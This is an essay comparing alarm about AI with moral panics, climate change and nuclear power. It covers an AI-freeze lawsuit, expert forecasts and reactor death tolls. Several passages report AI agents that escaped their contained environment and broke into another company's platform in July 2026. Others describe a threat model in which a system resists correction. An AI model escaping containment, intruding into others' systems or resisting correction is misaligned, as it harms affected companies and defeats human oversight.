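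Swenson reported for the Associated Press in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They allege that the companies violate California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. They also object to the pursuit of AGI itself and to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. No court had ruled on the claims by the following day, and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

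Much of the plaintiffs' case consists of the defendants' own words. The plaintiffs quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. The plaintiffs agree with the companies' warnings, writing that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

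The suit blames the defendants, but each of them can blame someone else. A laboratory that stopped work would leave the field to its competitors. President Trump supports rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China and has mostly encouraged the companies to police themselves, though Swenson notes that he is open to more guardrails. Congress had not regulated the technology. Executives can therefore blame competition, politicians can blame a rival state, and critics can blame politicians for leaving safety to the executives.

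Two days before the suit, Anthropic warned investors in papers for its sale of shares that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Beck thought that the largest modern hazards would be uninsurable, and a company that produces such a hazard now says much the same. The warning is weaker evidence of danger than it looks, because companies selling shares have good reason to list everything that could go wrong. Listing a risk makes it harder for shareholders who lose money to sue on the grounds that nobody told them about it.

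AI users are blamed and also blame others. Universities punish students for handing in AI-written work while encouraging them to use AI, a contradiction that *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) blames on the universities. Plaintiffs in wrongful death suits against OpenAI argue that ChatGPT's conversational design encouraged delusions and suicide, which places the fault in the product rather than the user. OpenAI is also a defendant in a suit by AI users in Florida and California, who accuse it, Anthropic, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by agreeing to slow down (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*).

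Ungar's roulette describes this well. It is also consistent with the Public Citizen suit, since he expected blame in a risk alarm to end up with powerful organisations, and the companies being sued are among the richest in the world. The complaint is hostile to them (one full paragraph reads "Defendants must be stopped"), although they are not the soft target that Cohen had in mind.

Beck's idea of organised irresponsibility fits less well. In the river example, no single plant discharged enough to make anyone ill. When AI agents break into a computer system, investigators can usually find out whose agents they were, and one laboratory might cause a disaster on its own. The idea fits the race between AI companies better than it fits accidents. Each company can say that its own decision to continue makes little difference while the others continue, but together those decisions determine how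 fast they all develop AI.

### Who takes the risk and who is exposed to it

Blaming a company makes more sense if it chose to run a risk and the people at risk did not. As Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann called possible damage a "risk" if it may follow from one's own decision and a "danger" if it comes from outside. A sixteenth-century sailor who chose to cross the Atlantic took the risk of meeting pirates, while an enslaved man on the same ship faced a danger, although the pirates were equally likely to capture both.

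Whether a hazard is a risk or a danger depends on what people know and can do. Rain was a danger until people had umbrellas, and someone who now leaves an umbrella at home takes a risk of getting wet. The same hazard can also be a risk for some people and a danger for others. Politicians who decide to operate nuclear reactors take a risk, while a person who lives across the border is exposed to a danger and has no vote on that decision.

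Paaßen and colleagues apply Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger to AI. A hospital manager who buys a program to rank patients by urgency takes a risk, while a patient whom the program ranks too low faces a danger. Luhmann ties trust to decisions, and the patient had no decision to make, so reassuring her that the program is trustworthy does not address her situation.

This helps explain why the public may remain uneasy when experts are hopeful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42 per cent of the public. Experts may be more hopeful because they know more, but many of them also help decide what AI systems do, and the survey cannot separate the effect of knowledge from that of control. The groups hardly differed on relationships, with 68.4 per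 cent of experts and 66.7 per cent of the public expecting people to become worse at forming meaningful ones.

Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger also helps explain disputes over blame. An executive who says that competitors will build superintelligence anyway describes it as a danger from outside her company. The plaintiffs in San Francisco describe it as a risk that she and a few others have chosen to take with everyone else's lives. Many people both take risks with AI and face dangers from other people's decisions about it. A programmer who relies on a chatbot takes the risk that its code will fail, but his choice gives him no say over whether a laboratory loses control of a much stronger system.

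The distinction cannot by itself separate a risk society from a moral panic. Hotel owners in Clacton could have said that other people's decisions to throw stones put them in danger. But the youths were breaking the law and the police could arrest them, whereas a laboratory that trains a larger model is doing what its investors pay it to do.

### Is AI alarm a moral panic in reverse?

Luccioni and LaCroix reject this reading. They regard the alarm as a moral panic with the usual roles reversed. In Cohen's account, respectable people denounce a weak group of outsiders. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the main people warning of catastrophic AI are the chief executives, chief scientists and major investors of the leading laboratories, and that the folk devil in these warnings is an imagined machine, a "fictional, hyper-capable, anthropomorphic projection of commercial software products".

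Luccioni and LaCroix argue that because "AI" can refer to a method, a chatbot, a data centre or a superintelligence that nobody has built, people can extend their fears of superintelligence to all the others. In their argument, companies gain from this in several ways. An executive who says that his product could end civilisation is also telling investors how powerful it is. Licences and expensive safety rules may keep out smaller competitors. Public debate about a future machine leaves less time to discuss the electricity, water, labour and copyrighted work that present systems use. And when agents hack a company, calling them "rogue" makes a security failure at OpenAI look like the software's fault. Protesters who talk about AI as a single being with its own intentions reinforce this impression without meaning to.

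Kayser-Bril gives a similar account of politics. Nuclear companies always played down the chance or the scale of an accident, but AI executives talk freely about catastrophe. In March 2023 some of them, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, a law aimed at more immediate problems such as discrimination. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the industry's language about existential risk, and she later pushed to weaken much of the act. Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed the power of this language than secretly agreed to use it. The order of events fits his suspicion but does not show that the warnings caused the act to be weakened.

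The theory explains well why companies warn of disaster while raising money to go faster, but it is much worse at explaining why people outside those companies give similar warnings. Luccioni and LaCroix mention that some of the field's most revered researchers have warned of existential risk, and that thousands of researchers and policymakers have signed open letters. They do not explain why so many people without a share in the profits would join a marketing campaign. The warnings are also older than the products. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos describes how Stephen Hawking and Musk popularised doomsday scenarios and influenced policy debate between 2014 and 2018. Hawking, a physicist, had no AI company to promote, though Musk had a stake in the industry.

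Warnings from former staff are even harder to explain as company promotion. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, when he left in what Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls a dramatic split. He founded the AI Futures Project, and he and his colleagues now want the whole industry to pause. People who gave warnings mainly to raise a company's value would probably stop after leaving it, or at least would not demand that it halt its main business.

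Almost everyone who speaks publicly about AI has something to gain. Kokotajlo's group depends on people taking its forecasts seriously, and academics can win grants and attention. Galanos describes rival groups of researchers competing to have their own account of AI accepted, which gives them a reason to seek status even where there is no money. This motive applies equally to those who call the danger exaggerated. Either view can also serve commercial interests. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he told Fridman's listeners that catastrophic risks were overstated, and a company with products to sell can benefit from that message.

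Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and recent politics both count against the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Luccioni and LaCroix report that opposition to data centres became one of the most bipartisan issues in the American elections of November 2026, and that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand had temporarily halted construction. Warnings of catastrophe were prominent in the news at the time, so they did not prevent this opposition, though they may have weakened it.

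The imagined folk devil is also less imaginary than it was. No superintelligence exists, but the agents that broke into another company's platform in July were real, and the plaintiffs in San Francisco cite other intrusions alongside their fears for the future. Luccioni and LaCroix have a stronger argument when they insist that OpenAI should answer for its agents under ordinary law, because that responsibility doesn't depend on whether the next generation of agents turns out to be harmless or lethal.

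Luccioni and LaCroix define moral panic as outrage that far exceeds the objective harm, but they treat existential risk as inflated without estimating how large it is. Evidence that someone profits from a warning is a reason to check it carefully, but the warning may still be right. There is no simple way to test warnings about existential risk, so the public has to rely on forecasters whose predictions differ by decades and on the companies that know most about the systems and have most to gain from them. Beck described this kind of dependence when he wrote about chemicals and radiation. Luccioni and LaCroix's best observations, about insiders who define the danger and then offer to manage it, therefore fit his theory more easily than Cohen's.

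## How far does concern about AI resemble concern about climate change?

Climate change is the standard example of a risk society issue. Carbon dioxide is invisible and mixes through the atmosphere, so a tonne released in Leeds has the same effect on the climate as a tonne released in Lagos. Nobody can feel a one-degree rise in the planet's average temperature, and people know about it only because scientists compile readings from thousands of thermometers. The gas comes mostly from ordinary activities such as heating homes, driving to work and making cement, nearly all of them legal and respectable. In *World at Risk* (2009), Beck treated climate change as an unintended result of successful industrialisation. People who want governments to act on AI often cite it as a precedent, a danger that experts saw coming and politicians were slow to address.

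### The summer of 1988

By the end of the 1970s, scientists thought global warming was the most likely outcome and expected it to become evident around 2000, according to *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics. The public became fully aware of it only in the summer of 1988, when a severe drought struck the United States and James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told a Senate committee that the warming had already begun. The New World's *the heatwave that first hit home* describes two large dice that Hansen had made for breakfast television. A fair one represented the weather before 1980, and a loaded one showed how warming made droughts and storms more likely. Within months, Margaret Thatcher warned the Royal Society about "a massive experiment with the system of this planet itself".

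The dice also illustrate a difficulty scientists faced that summer. A loaded die comes up six more often, but nobody can say that the loading caused a particular six. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist who wrote a newspaper column during the drought, described researchers phoning one another about how to handle reporters. They were thrilled to have an audience of millions, but calling the drought a sign of global warming would have gone beyond what they knew. The reporters, however, were calling because of the drought and would have less reason to call once it rained.

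In *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, Ungar (1992) used the episode to explain how environmental problems gain and lose attention. Other sociologists had described social problems as competing for limited space in public arenas such as newspapers and legislatures. Ungar added that success also depends on the audience's willingness to listen. Scientists' claims had attracted little public notice until the drought created what he called a social scare. He concluded that such claims do best when they "piggyback on dramatic real-world events". As the drought receded, people became less receptive, demands for action weakened, and global warming lost its standing as a "celebrity" problem. Someone who looked only at how public concern rose and fell might have called it a panic, even though the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere increased every year.

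The hole in the ozone layer raised much more public concern than global warming did in the same years. The layer absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation, and in 1985 British scientists reported that it was thinning badly over Antarctica each spring. Two years later, governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the chemicals responsible, which manufacturers used in aerosol sprays and refrigerators. Ungar compared the two problems in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* and elsewhere. He argued that the ozone threat came with "bridging metaphors", images from popular culture that let people grasp a scientific idea without learning the science. People could picture a protective shield with a hole that let harmful rays through. The threat was also a "hot crisis", meaning that the danger felt immediate and concrete. People could talk about skin cancer, put on sunscreen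 and buy a different deodorant. Global warming offered nothing so vivid, and the word "greenhouse" suggests a place where things grow well.

The ozone metaphor was so successful that people misapplied it to climate change. Meira Cartea (2016) reports in *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* that eight out of ten Spaniards wrongly think the ozone hole is the key physical cause of climate change.

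AI has plenty of bridging metaphors. Decades of films about rebellious machines have made the danger easy to picture without any knowledge of computer science, and the agents that escaped from OpenAI in July 2026 supplied a dramatic event. In this respect AI is more like the ozone hole than like global warming. But the Spanish finding suggests how an easy image can mislead. Films have taught people to picture a machine that hates them, while researchers who fear a loss of control mostly worry about a system that competently pursues the wrong goal.

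### Climate concern as moral panic

Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought that global warming could cause anxiety but not a moral panic, because it had no folk devil. Rohloff (2012), in *Climate Change, Moral Panic, and Civilization*, chose climate change for her doctoral thesis partly because it fitted the concept of moral panic so badly and would therefore be a strong test of it. She read texts from 1800 onwards, including books of manners, environmental writing and recent guides to green living. She also interviewed eight people involved in climate campaigns or related work and seven who were not, and compared climate change with alcohol, illegal drugs, obesity, terrorism and tobacco.

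Concern about climate change had many of the features of a moral panic that Cohen and Garland had described. In the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), the former American vice-president Al Gore called climate change more a moral issue than a political one. A New Zealand television programme, *Wa$ted*, showed wasteful householders in the style of a police mugshot, with the word "guilty" across the screen. Some green guides described warming as one symptom of a society that consumed too much, which matched Garland's criterion that the problem be seen as a sign of wider decline.

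Rohloff counted the new green guides published each year as one measure of concern. The number peaked in 1990, soon after the drought, and rose much higher in 2008, after Hurricane Katrina and Gore's film. The timing fits Ungar's argument about dramatic events. But the count is a weak measure of public worry, because publishers copy one another's successes and some of the guides, such as one that told its most wasteful readers they could save £4,000 a year, were as much about money as about the climate.

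Folk devils were harder to find. Rohloff's candidates included climate sceptics, big corporations, governments, drivers of large cars and the extremely rich, most of whom have far more power than the Mods and Rockers had. Her interviewees did not settle on any of them, mainly because those who were not campaigners counted themselves among the culprits. They thought some people worse than others, but it is hard to condemn a group to which one belongs. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common this attitude was, though one would expect it with a hazard to which almost everybody contributes.

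Rohloff did not think that people were overreacting to climate change. She wanted "panic" to mean a perceived crisis in how people regulate themselves and one another, whether or not their response fitted the facts. She cites the sociologist David Altheide, who observed that researchers mostly did not apply the term to reactions to the attacks of 11 September 2001, because so many people regarded fear of terrorism as legitimate. Most had also avoided applying it to concern about tobacco. These cases gave her a good reason for her definition, because if sociologists say "panic" only about fears they do not share, their use of the word reflects their own views more than the nature of the fears.

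Her remedy has a drawback, because most readers will take "panic" to mean overreaction however a researcher defines it. When Rohloff submitted an article on the subject to a journal, a reviewer called her a climate change sceptic and her article denial, even though she had explained that she was not trying to debunk anything.

The reaction against climate science could also be called a moral panic. Ungar returned to moral panic in *The Artful Creation of Global Moral Panic* (2011), a chapter subtitled "Climatic Folk Devils, Environmental Evangelicals, and the Coming Catastrophe". Rohloff cites it for the reaction of sceptics, some of whom claim that scientists and campaigners are conspiring to exaggerate the evidence. Brisman and South likewise argue in *New "Folk Devils," Denials and Climate Change* (2015) that organised opponents of climate science tried to make folk devils of the scientists.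 Scientists are much easier to portray as folk devils than a gas is, because they are identifiable people whose salaries and private emails can be used against them. In 2009 someone published more than a thousand emails taken from the University of East Anglia, and sceptics presented them as proof of fraud, but several inquiries found no fraud.

*Between Moral and Climate Crisis*, a review of research on media coverage, identifies two distinct panics. One is rooted in sceptical arguments and works "in reverse" by stressing how uncertain the danger is. Ruiu (2019), in *Moral Panics and Newspaper Reporting in Britain*, applied moral panic theory to 958 news articles from 1988 to 2016 and linked the reporting to think tanks' strategies of denial. Rohloff adds a third possible panic, in which campaigners make a folk devil of the "denier", a word that recalls Holocaust denial. A risk society issue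 can therefore contain moral panics about the people who argue over it. Something similar may be happening with AI, where "doomer" has become an insult and some of the angriest writing is about the other side's motives.

### Denial as the opposite of panic

Rohloff reports that Garland and the criminologist Michael Welch treat panic and denial as opposites, one an overreaction and the other an underreaction. Cohen drew on this contrast to suggest that people might deliberately create "good" moral panics to overcome the denial of atrocities. Critcher would regard a "good moral panic" as a contradiction in terms. In *Whose side were we on?*, Cohen (2011) argued that moral panics are inherently normative and that those who study them have to take sides. David and colleagues explain that he thought pollution and climate change deserved public concern, and noticed that the people raising such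 issues had become more like the sociologists who study panics.

In *States of Denial* (2001), Cohen distinguished three forms of denial. People may deny the facts, accept the facts but deny what they mean, or accept both without changing their behaviour. In the case of climate change, one person may say that the planet is not warming, another may say that it is warming naturally, and a third may fully accept the scientists' reports but keep flying.

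Frightening people out of denial may not work. Some of the non-campaigners Rohloff interviewed avoided sad or alarming coverage, such as pictures of polar bears in danger, when they saw little hope of helping. She concluded that trying to engineer a good panic could increase denial instead of reducing it.

Cohen's third form of denial is the easiest to recognise in AI. An executive who says that his product might end civilisation but keeps building it looks like a clear case. He may answer that a careful company should not leave the field to careless ones, which is at least an argument that people can examine. The first two forms are harder to apply. When someone denies that the planet is warming, others can point to temperature records. A person who doubts that AI could escape human control is disputing a forecast. Calling this doubt denial assumes that the forecast is right, just as calling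 the concern a panic assumes that it is wrong.

### What scientists know about each hazard

Climate scientists can measure the hazard fairly directly. The air held about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industrialisation and about 315 in 1958, when continuous measurements began at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. It now holds more than 420, and the planet has warmed by more than 1°C. For AI, METR estimates that in the spring of 2026 the length of software task the best systems could reliably complete roughly doubled. But this trend measures what AI can do, not how much danger comes with it, which is still disputed.

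Scientists have known since the nineteenth century how burning coal warms the planet. Carbon dioxide lets sunlight in and absorbs some of the heat on its way out. Each doubling of its concentration adds roughly the same amount of warming, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change puts at between 2.5 and 4°C. An engineer can therefore estimate how much warming a new power station will add. Nobody can make a similar estimate of how much a new data centre adds to the risk of losing control of AI. People who fear this do have a causal account, in which training gives a system goals that its makers did not intend and the system then resists correction. The break-in of July 2026 supports one step of that account by showing that agents can get out of an environment meant to contain them, but it does not show how likely the remaining steps are.

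This difference affects what experts could agree on. In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of papers on global climate change and found none that rejected the view that humans were warming the planet. Experts on AI disagree about causes as well as timing, and the International AI Safety Report records their disagreement but cannot resolve it.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which many people have described as an IPCC for AI. The comparison is reasonable as a description of how the panel will work, since its reports are to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is close to the IPCC's own formula. But the IPCC could report broad agreement because the research had already produced it, whereas the AI panel's most accurate conclusion, for some years at least, may be that its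 members disagree.

It would be unfair to hold AI research to the standard of climate science today. As late as 1995, the IPCC said only that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. AI research in 2026 is more like climate science at that stage, except that AI researchers don't yet agree on the mechanism of harm. Climate scientists in 1995 already agreed on the mechanism of warming and were arguing over whether its effects had become visible.

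### How much time there is

Around 2005, according to AIP, the American media first reported clearly that scientists had resolved the controversy over climate change. Scientific opinion had formed about 25 years earlier. The public would have about as long to catch up with expert opinion on AI if artificial general intelligence arrives around 2050, as the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert predicts, but almost no time if it arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project predicts.

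Climate change is slow, which let governments put off decisions but also gave scientists decades to collect evidence. Each year's emissions add a small part of the total warming, so waiting a year for more certainty makes the problem slightly worse. With AI, waiting a year could do much more harm if a single system could cause a catastrophe, but might do almost none if no system could. People who accept the same evidence can therefore disagree sharply about whether to wait for more.

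AI and climate change also differ in how easily mistakes can be reversed. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and the warming it causes will last even if emissions stop. A company can quickly switch off a dangerous AI model if it holds the only copy. Once other people have copies, the company can't control them, just as an oil company can't control carbon dioxide that has already been emitted.

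### Who profits, who warns and who pays

During the climate debate, corporations and conservatives spent large sums to spread doubt that emissions could do serious harm, according to AIP. The most prominent warnings came from scientists in universities and government agencies, whose income did not depend on selling oil. Many people learned from this to distrust an industry that calls its product safe. That lesson helps little with AI, because the industry's leaders are among those who call their product dangerous.

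The history of the climate debate may still help people spot the AI industry's self-interest, but they need to look at how companies respond to particular laws. A company can acknowledge a danger in general while opposing every measure that would cost it money. Large oil companies have done this for years, and Kayser-Bril suspects that the AI industry did something similar while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act.

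The clearest contrast at present is in party division. Antonio and Brulle (2011) describe the American split over global warming as part of a wider polarisation over free-market policy. In 2022 the Pew Research Center found that 78 per cent of Democrats and 23 per cent of Republicans considered climate change a major threat. In 2025 it found that 51 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. The two questions are different, but their wording can hardly explain why the gap was 55 points for climate change and 1 point for AI.

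This agreement may not last. Thatcher and the elder George Bush, both conservatives, took up global warming in 1988. Fierce arguments began when people started to discuss the cost of regulating emissions. If a law on AI threatened jobs or share prices as seriously as a carbon tax threatens a coal town, the parties might divide over AI too.

The benefits of fossil fuels are easier to separate from the hazard than the benefits of AI are. A family can heat its house with electricity from wind instead of coal. With AI, the ability that makes a system useful may also make it dangerous. For example, a model that can help a hospital find flaws in its software can also help a thief find them. But a halt to larger models would leave people with the ones they already use, whereas a country that gave up fossil fuels overnight would lose much of its heating.

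Almost everybody emits carbon dioxide, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. This also resembles the ozone problem, in which a small number of chemical companies made most of the harmful gases and governments could regulate them by treaty. But those companies had substitutes to sell, whereas an AI company asked to give up its most capable model has nothing equivalent to offer its customers.

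### How far the precedent goes

The history of climate concern weakens several common reasons for dismissing alarm about AI. Attention to global warming collapsed after 1988 while the hazard was growing, so a fall in attention to AI would not show that the fear was baseless. Gore's moral language and the mugshots on television did not make the physics wrong, and the overheated parts of the AI debate do not show whether AI is dangerous. Climate change also shows that waiting until everyone agrees can have serious consequences for governments.

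The comparison with climate change is weak evidence that the warnings about AI are correct. Experts warned about the climate, people ignored them, and the experts were right, but one can also pick precedents with the opposite result. The people who warned that LSD damaged chromosomes, or that mad cow disease might kill millions, also had relevant expertise. Climate scientists earned their authority through decades of measurement and a mechanism that anyone could test, and the analogy does not give researchers who worry about AI the same authority.

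People concerned about AI could start measuring its hazards before everyone agrees on how large they are, as climate scientists did. Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa when few people were worried about it, thirty years before James Hansen testified to Congress about global warming. An equivalent for AI might be a public record, kept the same way every year, of how often systems deceive their users or escape the environments built to contain them.

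## Were fears of nuclear power and genetically modified crops overreactions?

People who doubt the warnings about AI often point to nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops. Both technologies frightened much of the public, and some governments restricted or abandoned them, yet neither has killed people on anything like the scale many feared. Whether the fear was an overreaction also depends on what it led people to do, what harm it caused, and whether it helped keep the death toll low.

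### Three reactor accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, and according to Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?*, later studies of people living nearby found no clear link between the accident and long-term illness.

The Chernobyl explosion killed two workers. Another 134 plant workers and firefighters developed radiation sickness, and 28 of them died within weeks. Nineteen more had died by 2006, mostly from causes such as heart attacks and liver disease that may have been unrelated to the accident. The clearest effect on the public was thyroid cancer in people who, as children, had drunk milk containing radioactive iodine. Between 1991 and 2015, doctors in Ukraine, Belarus and the exposed parts of Russia found 19,233 cases among people who had been under 18 at the time of the accident.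 The United Nations committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, attributed about a quarter of these, or 4,800, to the fallout. Most patients survive this cancer. Fifteen had died by 2005, and if 2 to 8 per cent eventually die of it, the total will be 96 to 385.

Gale (2026), in *Chernobyl at 40 years*, gives different figures of about 7,000 extra thyroid cancers and fewer than ten deaths. Gale is a doctor who flew to Moscow in 1986 to treat the worst injured. He finds no convincing evidence of extra birth defects or of an increase in other cancers, though he accepts that a small increase could have gone undetected.

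Chernobyl's estimated death toll therefore depends on how many deaths are attributed to the low doses that millions of people received. Our World in Data gives these doses little weight and estimates 300 to 500 deaths in total. The World Health Organization estimated up to 9,000 extra cancer deaths in 2006, as UN News reported in *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* estimates about 27,000, with a range from 12,000 to 57,000. In *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On*, Baverstock and Williams (2006) thought the focus on thyroid cancer had diverted attention from other possible effects.

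At Fukushima, where a tsunami disabled the cooling systems in March 2011, radiation did much less harm than the response to it. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation, a worker who had lung cancer, and 2,313 to the evacuation. More than 160,000 people left the area, some under orders and others out of fear, and many spent months in crowded gyms and schools. Patients lost their places in care homes and hospitals. The earthquake and tsunami had wrecked the same region, so nobody can completely separate their effects from those of the nuclear accident.

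Doctors found far more thyroid cancer than expected among Fukushima's children. UNSCEAR concluded that ultrasensitive screening had revealed abnormalities that would otherwise have gone unnoticed (UN Information Service, 2021). The timing supports this conclusion, since the cancers appeared one to three years after the accident, whereas those after Chernobyl began to appear after four or five (Japan's Ministry of the Environment).

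### If coal replaces nuclear power

Electricity has to come from somewhere, so the danger of a reactor matters less than how it compares with the danger of other sources. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* divides the deaths from each source, including those from accidents and air pollution, by the terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity that source produced. One TWh is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

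| Source | Deaths per TWh | Deaths per 100 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | 2,460 |
| Oil | 18 | 1,800 |
| Gas | 3 | 300 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 | 130 |
| Wind | 0.04 | 4 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 3 |
| Solar | 0.02 | 2 |

If a country replaced reactors producing 100 TWh a year, enough for about 15 million people, with coal plants, deaths from generating that electricity would rise from about 3 a year to about 2,460. The nuclear figure is based on 2,747 deaths at Chernobyl and Fukushima, spread over the 96,876 TWh that the world's reactors generated between 1965 and 2021.

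This comparison may favour nuclear power, because the coal figure consists mostly of deaths that researchers inferred from large populations' exposure to polluted air, while the nuclear figure leaves out most of the deaths that could be inferred similarly from low doses of radiation. Including those deaths still leaves nuclear power's death rate far below coal's. If Chernobyl eventually kills 27,000 people, nuclear power's rate rises to about 30 deaths per 100 TWh. With Greenpeace's estimate of 93,000 deaths, it rises to 98, which is still a twenty-fifth of the rate for coal.

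The coal figure is also uncertain, because it describes European power stations with good filters and rests on research published in 2007. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020) uses newer work on air pollution to calculate that the world average could be between 93 and 224 deaths per TWh, or 9,300 to 22,400 deaths in the example. A country that replaced its reactors with wind and solar power would avoid nearly all of these deaths, though it would save more lives by using the new turbines and panels to close coal plants.

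### What it cost to close reactors

Germany had 17 reactors in March 2011. Within months of the Fukushima accident, it had permanently closed eight and decided to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of the closures up to 2017. They trained a machine learning model on hourly records of electricity demand, weather, prices and power plant output, then used it to predict how much each plant would produce with and without the phase-out. They needed a model because much else was changing, including Germany's renewable capacity, which more than doubled between 2010 and 2017. The output of its coal plants stayed roughly constant over that period, but in the model it would have fallen if the reactors had stayed open.

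Jarvis and colleagues estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out cost $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* put this at about 1,100 deaths and $8.7 billion a year, or roughly $8 million a death. The journal version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) puts the toll at 24,000 early deaths, but this figure deserves less weight because WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power.

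The closures also removed the risk of an accident at those reactors. Suppose that a severe accident would cost €500 billion. Closing ten reactors at a cost of €3 billion a year would then be worthwhile only if their combined chance of such an accident was at least 0.6 per cent a year, or 1.6 per cent if closure cost €8 billion a year. If all of the world's 400 or so reactors were equally dangerous, there would be a severe accident about every four years on the first figure and every 19 months on the second, whereas there have been two of the highest grade in forty years. Someone could still favour closure because of nuclear waste or a strong aversion to catastrophe, but would have to accept many deaths as a result.

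In Japan, the harm from shutting down reactors came partly from hot weather. Reactors had supplied about 30 per cent of the country's electricity, and by May 2012 all were offline. To prevent blackouts, the government asked regions to cut their summer consumption by up to 15 per cent and told households to set air conditioners no lower than 28°C. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, compared the effect of hot weather on deaths in regions with different targets. The targets depended largely on how much each region had relied on nuclear power, and Okinawa, which had no reactors, had no target. Hot days became deadlier where the targets were higher. They estimated that the campaigns led to nearly 7,710 early deaths a year.

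He and Tanaka's estimate of deaths from the electricity-saving campaign is, for each year, more than three times the official toll of the evacuation, and it depends on one statistical design. An earlier study by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that higher electricity prices after the accident increased deaths in winter but not in summer. He and Tanaka reply that prices explain only 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in consumption, because most people saved electricity out of public spirit or social pressure. Even if their estimate is right, closing the reactors did not make the deaths inevitable, since the government could have protected old people's air conditioning and cut other uses first.

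Most countries did not follow Germany in closing nuclear plants after Fukushima. *In the Shadow of Tomioka*, a paper from the London School of Economics, observes that long-standing critics of nuclear power saw the accident as a vindication, yet plans to expand nuclear power survived in most places. Since the same accident led to very different policies, public fear cannot fully explain the closures.

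### Nuclear catastrophism

Adam Burgess, a sociologist who criticised British precautions over mobile phones, thinks that people came to remember disasters that had not happened. In *Environmental Risk Narratives in Historical Perspective*, Burgess (2019) uses "nuclear catastrophism" to mean a story in which scientists and companies foolishly try to harness an uncontrollable force and either destroy everything or narrowly avoid doing so. People can keep believing the story despite evidence against it because it is about what might have happened. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody, but for decades afterwards writers published books about the race to prevent catastrophe there, with hour-by-hour accounts of the control room.

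Burgess quotes British newspapers from the days after Chernobyl. The *Daily Mail* announced "2000 dead in atom horror", and the *Express* repeated the number and added that thousands more were doomed. Two people had died in the explosion, so the reported death toll was a gross exaggeration of the kind that Cohen found at Clacton. The *Express* forecast was more defensible, because thousands of later deaths is within the range that the World Health Organization and the Union of Concerned Scientists gave twenty years afterwards, although its journalists could not have known that.

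His most serious charge is that the story harms the people it is meant to defend. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, found that people labelled victims came to think of themselves as invalids with no control over their future. Some became overcautious about their health and others became reckless. After Fukushima, even some medical and charity workers refused to enter the area. Shunichi Yamashita, a doctor from Nagasaki who had spent his career studying radiation survivors, told residents that the doses were low and advised them to smile and relax. People accused him of deceiving them, and in 2013 he had to stop running the health survey of the evacuees.

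Burgess is right that fear was itself a hazard. Gale and the UN agencies also count psychological damage among the main effects of these accidents. But Burgess tends to blame the story told about the accidents for reactions that may have had more ordinary causes. A family that loses its home, its farm and its neighbours has good reason to be depressed, whatever the newspapers print. The Soviet government concealed the Chernobyl accident while children drank contaminated milk, and after that it was sensible to distrust officials who said there was nothing to worry about. At Fukushima in March 2011, the authorities did not know how much radiation would escape. They extended the evacuation zone from 3 to 10 and then to 20 kilometres while the reactors were still failing, and nobody knows how many people would have died if everyone had stayed.

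### Why the death toll is low

The low death toll from nuclear power does not prove that fear of it was needless, since that fear may have helped to make it safe. The Chernobyl reactor had no containment building, the steel and concrete shell meant to hold in radioactive material if the core melts. The Fukushima reactors did have containment shells, and although at least one probably leaked, they were one reason that accident did less harm. After Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency began to promote designs with built-in safety features (Aytbaev, Grigoriev and colleagues, 2020).

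This argument justifies some reactions better than others. It supports the people who demanded containment buildings, inspectors and evacuation plans, and it counts against the Japanese officials who assumed a serious accident was impossible. It gives little reason to close a reactor that already had these protections while coal plants kept running.

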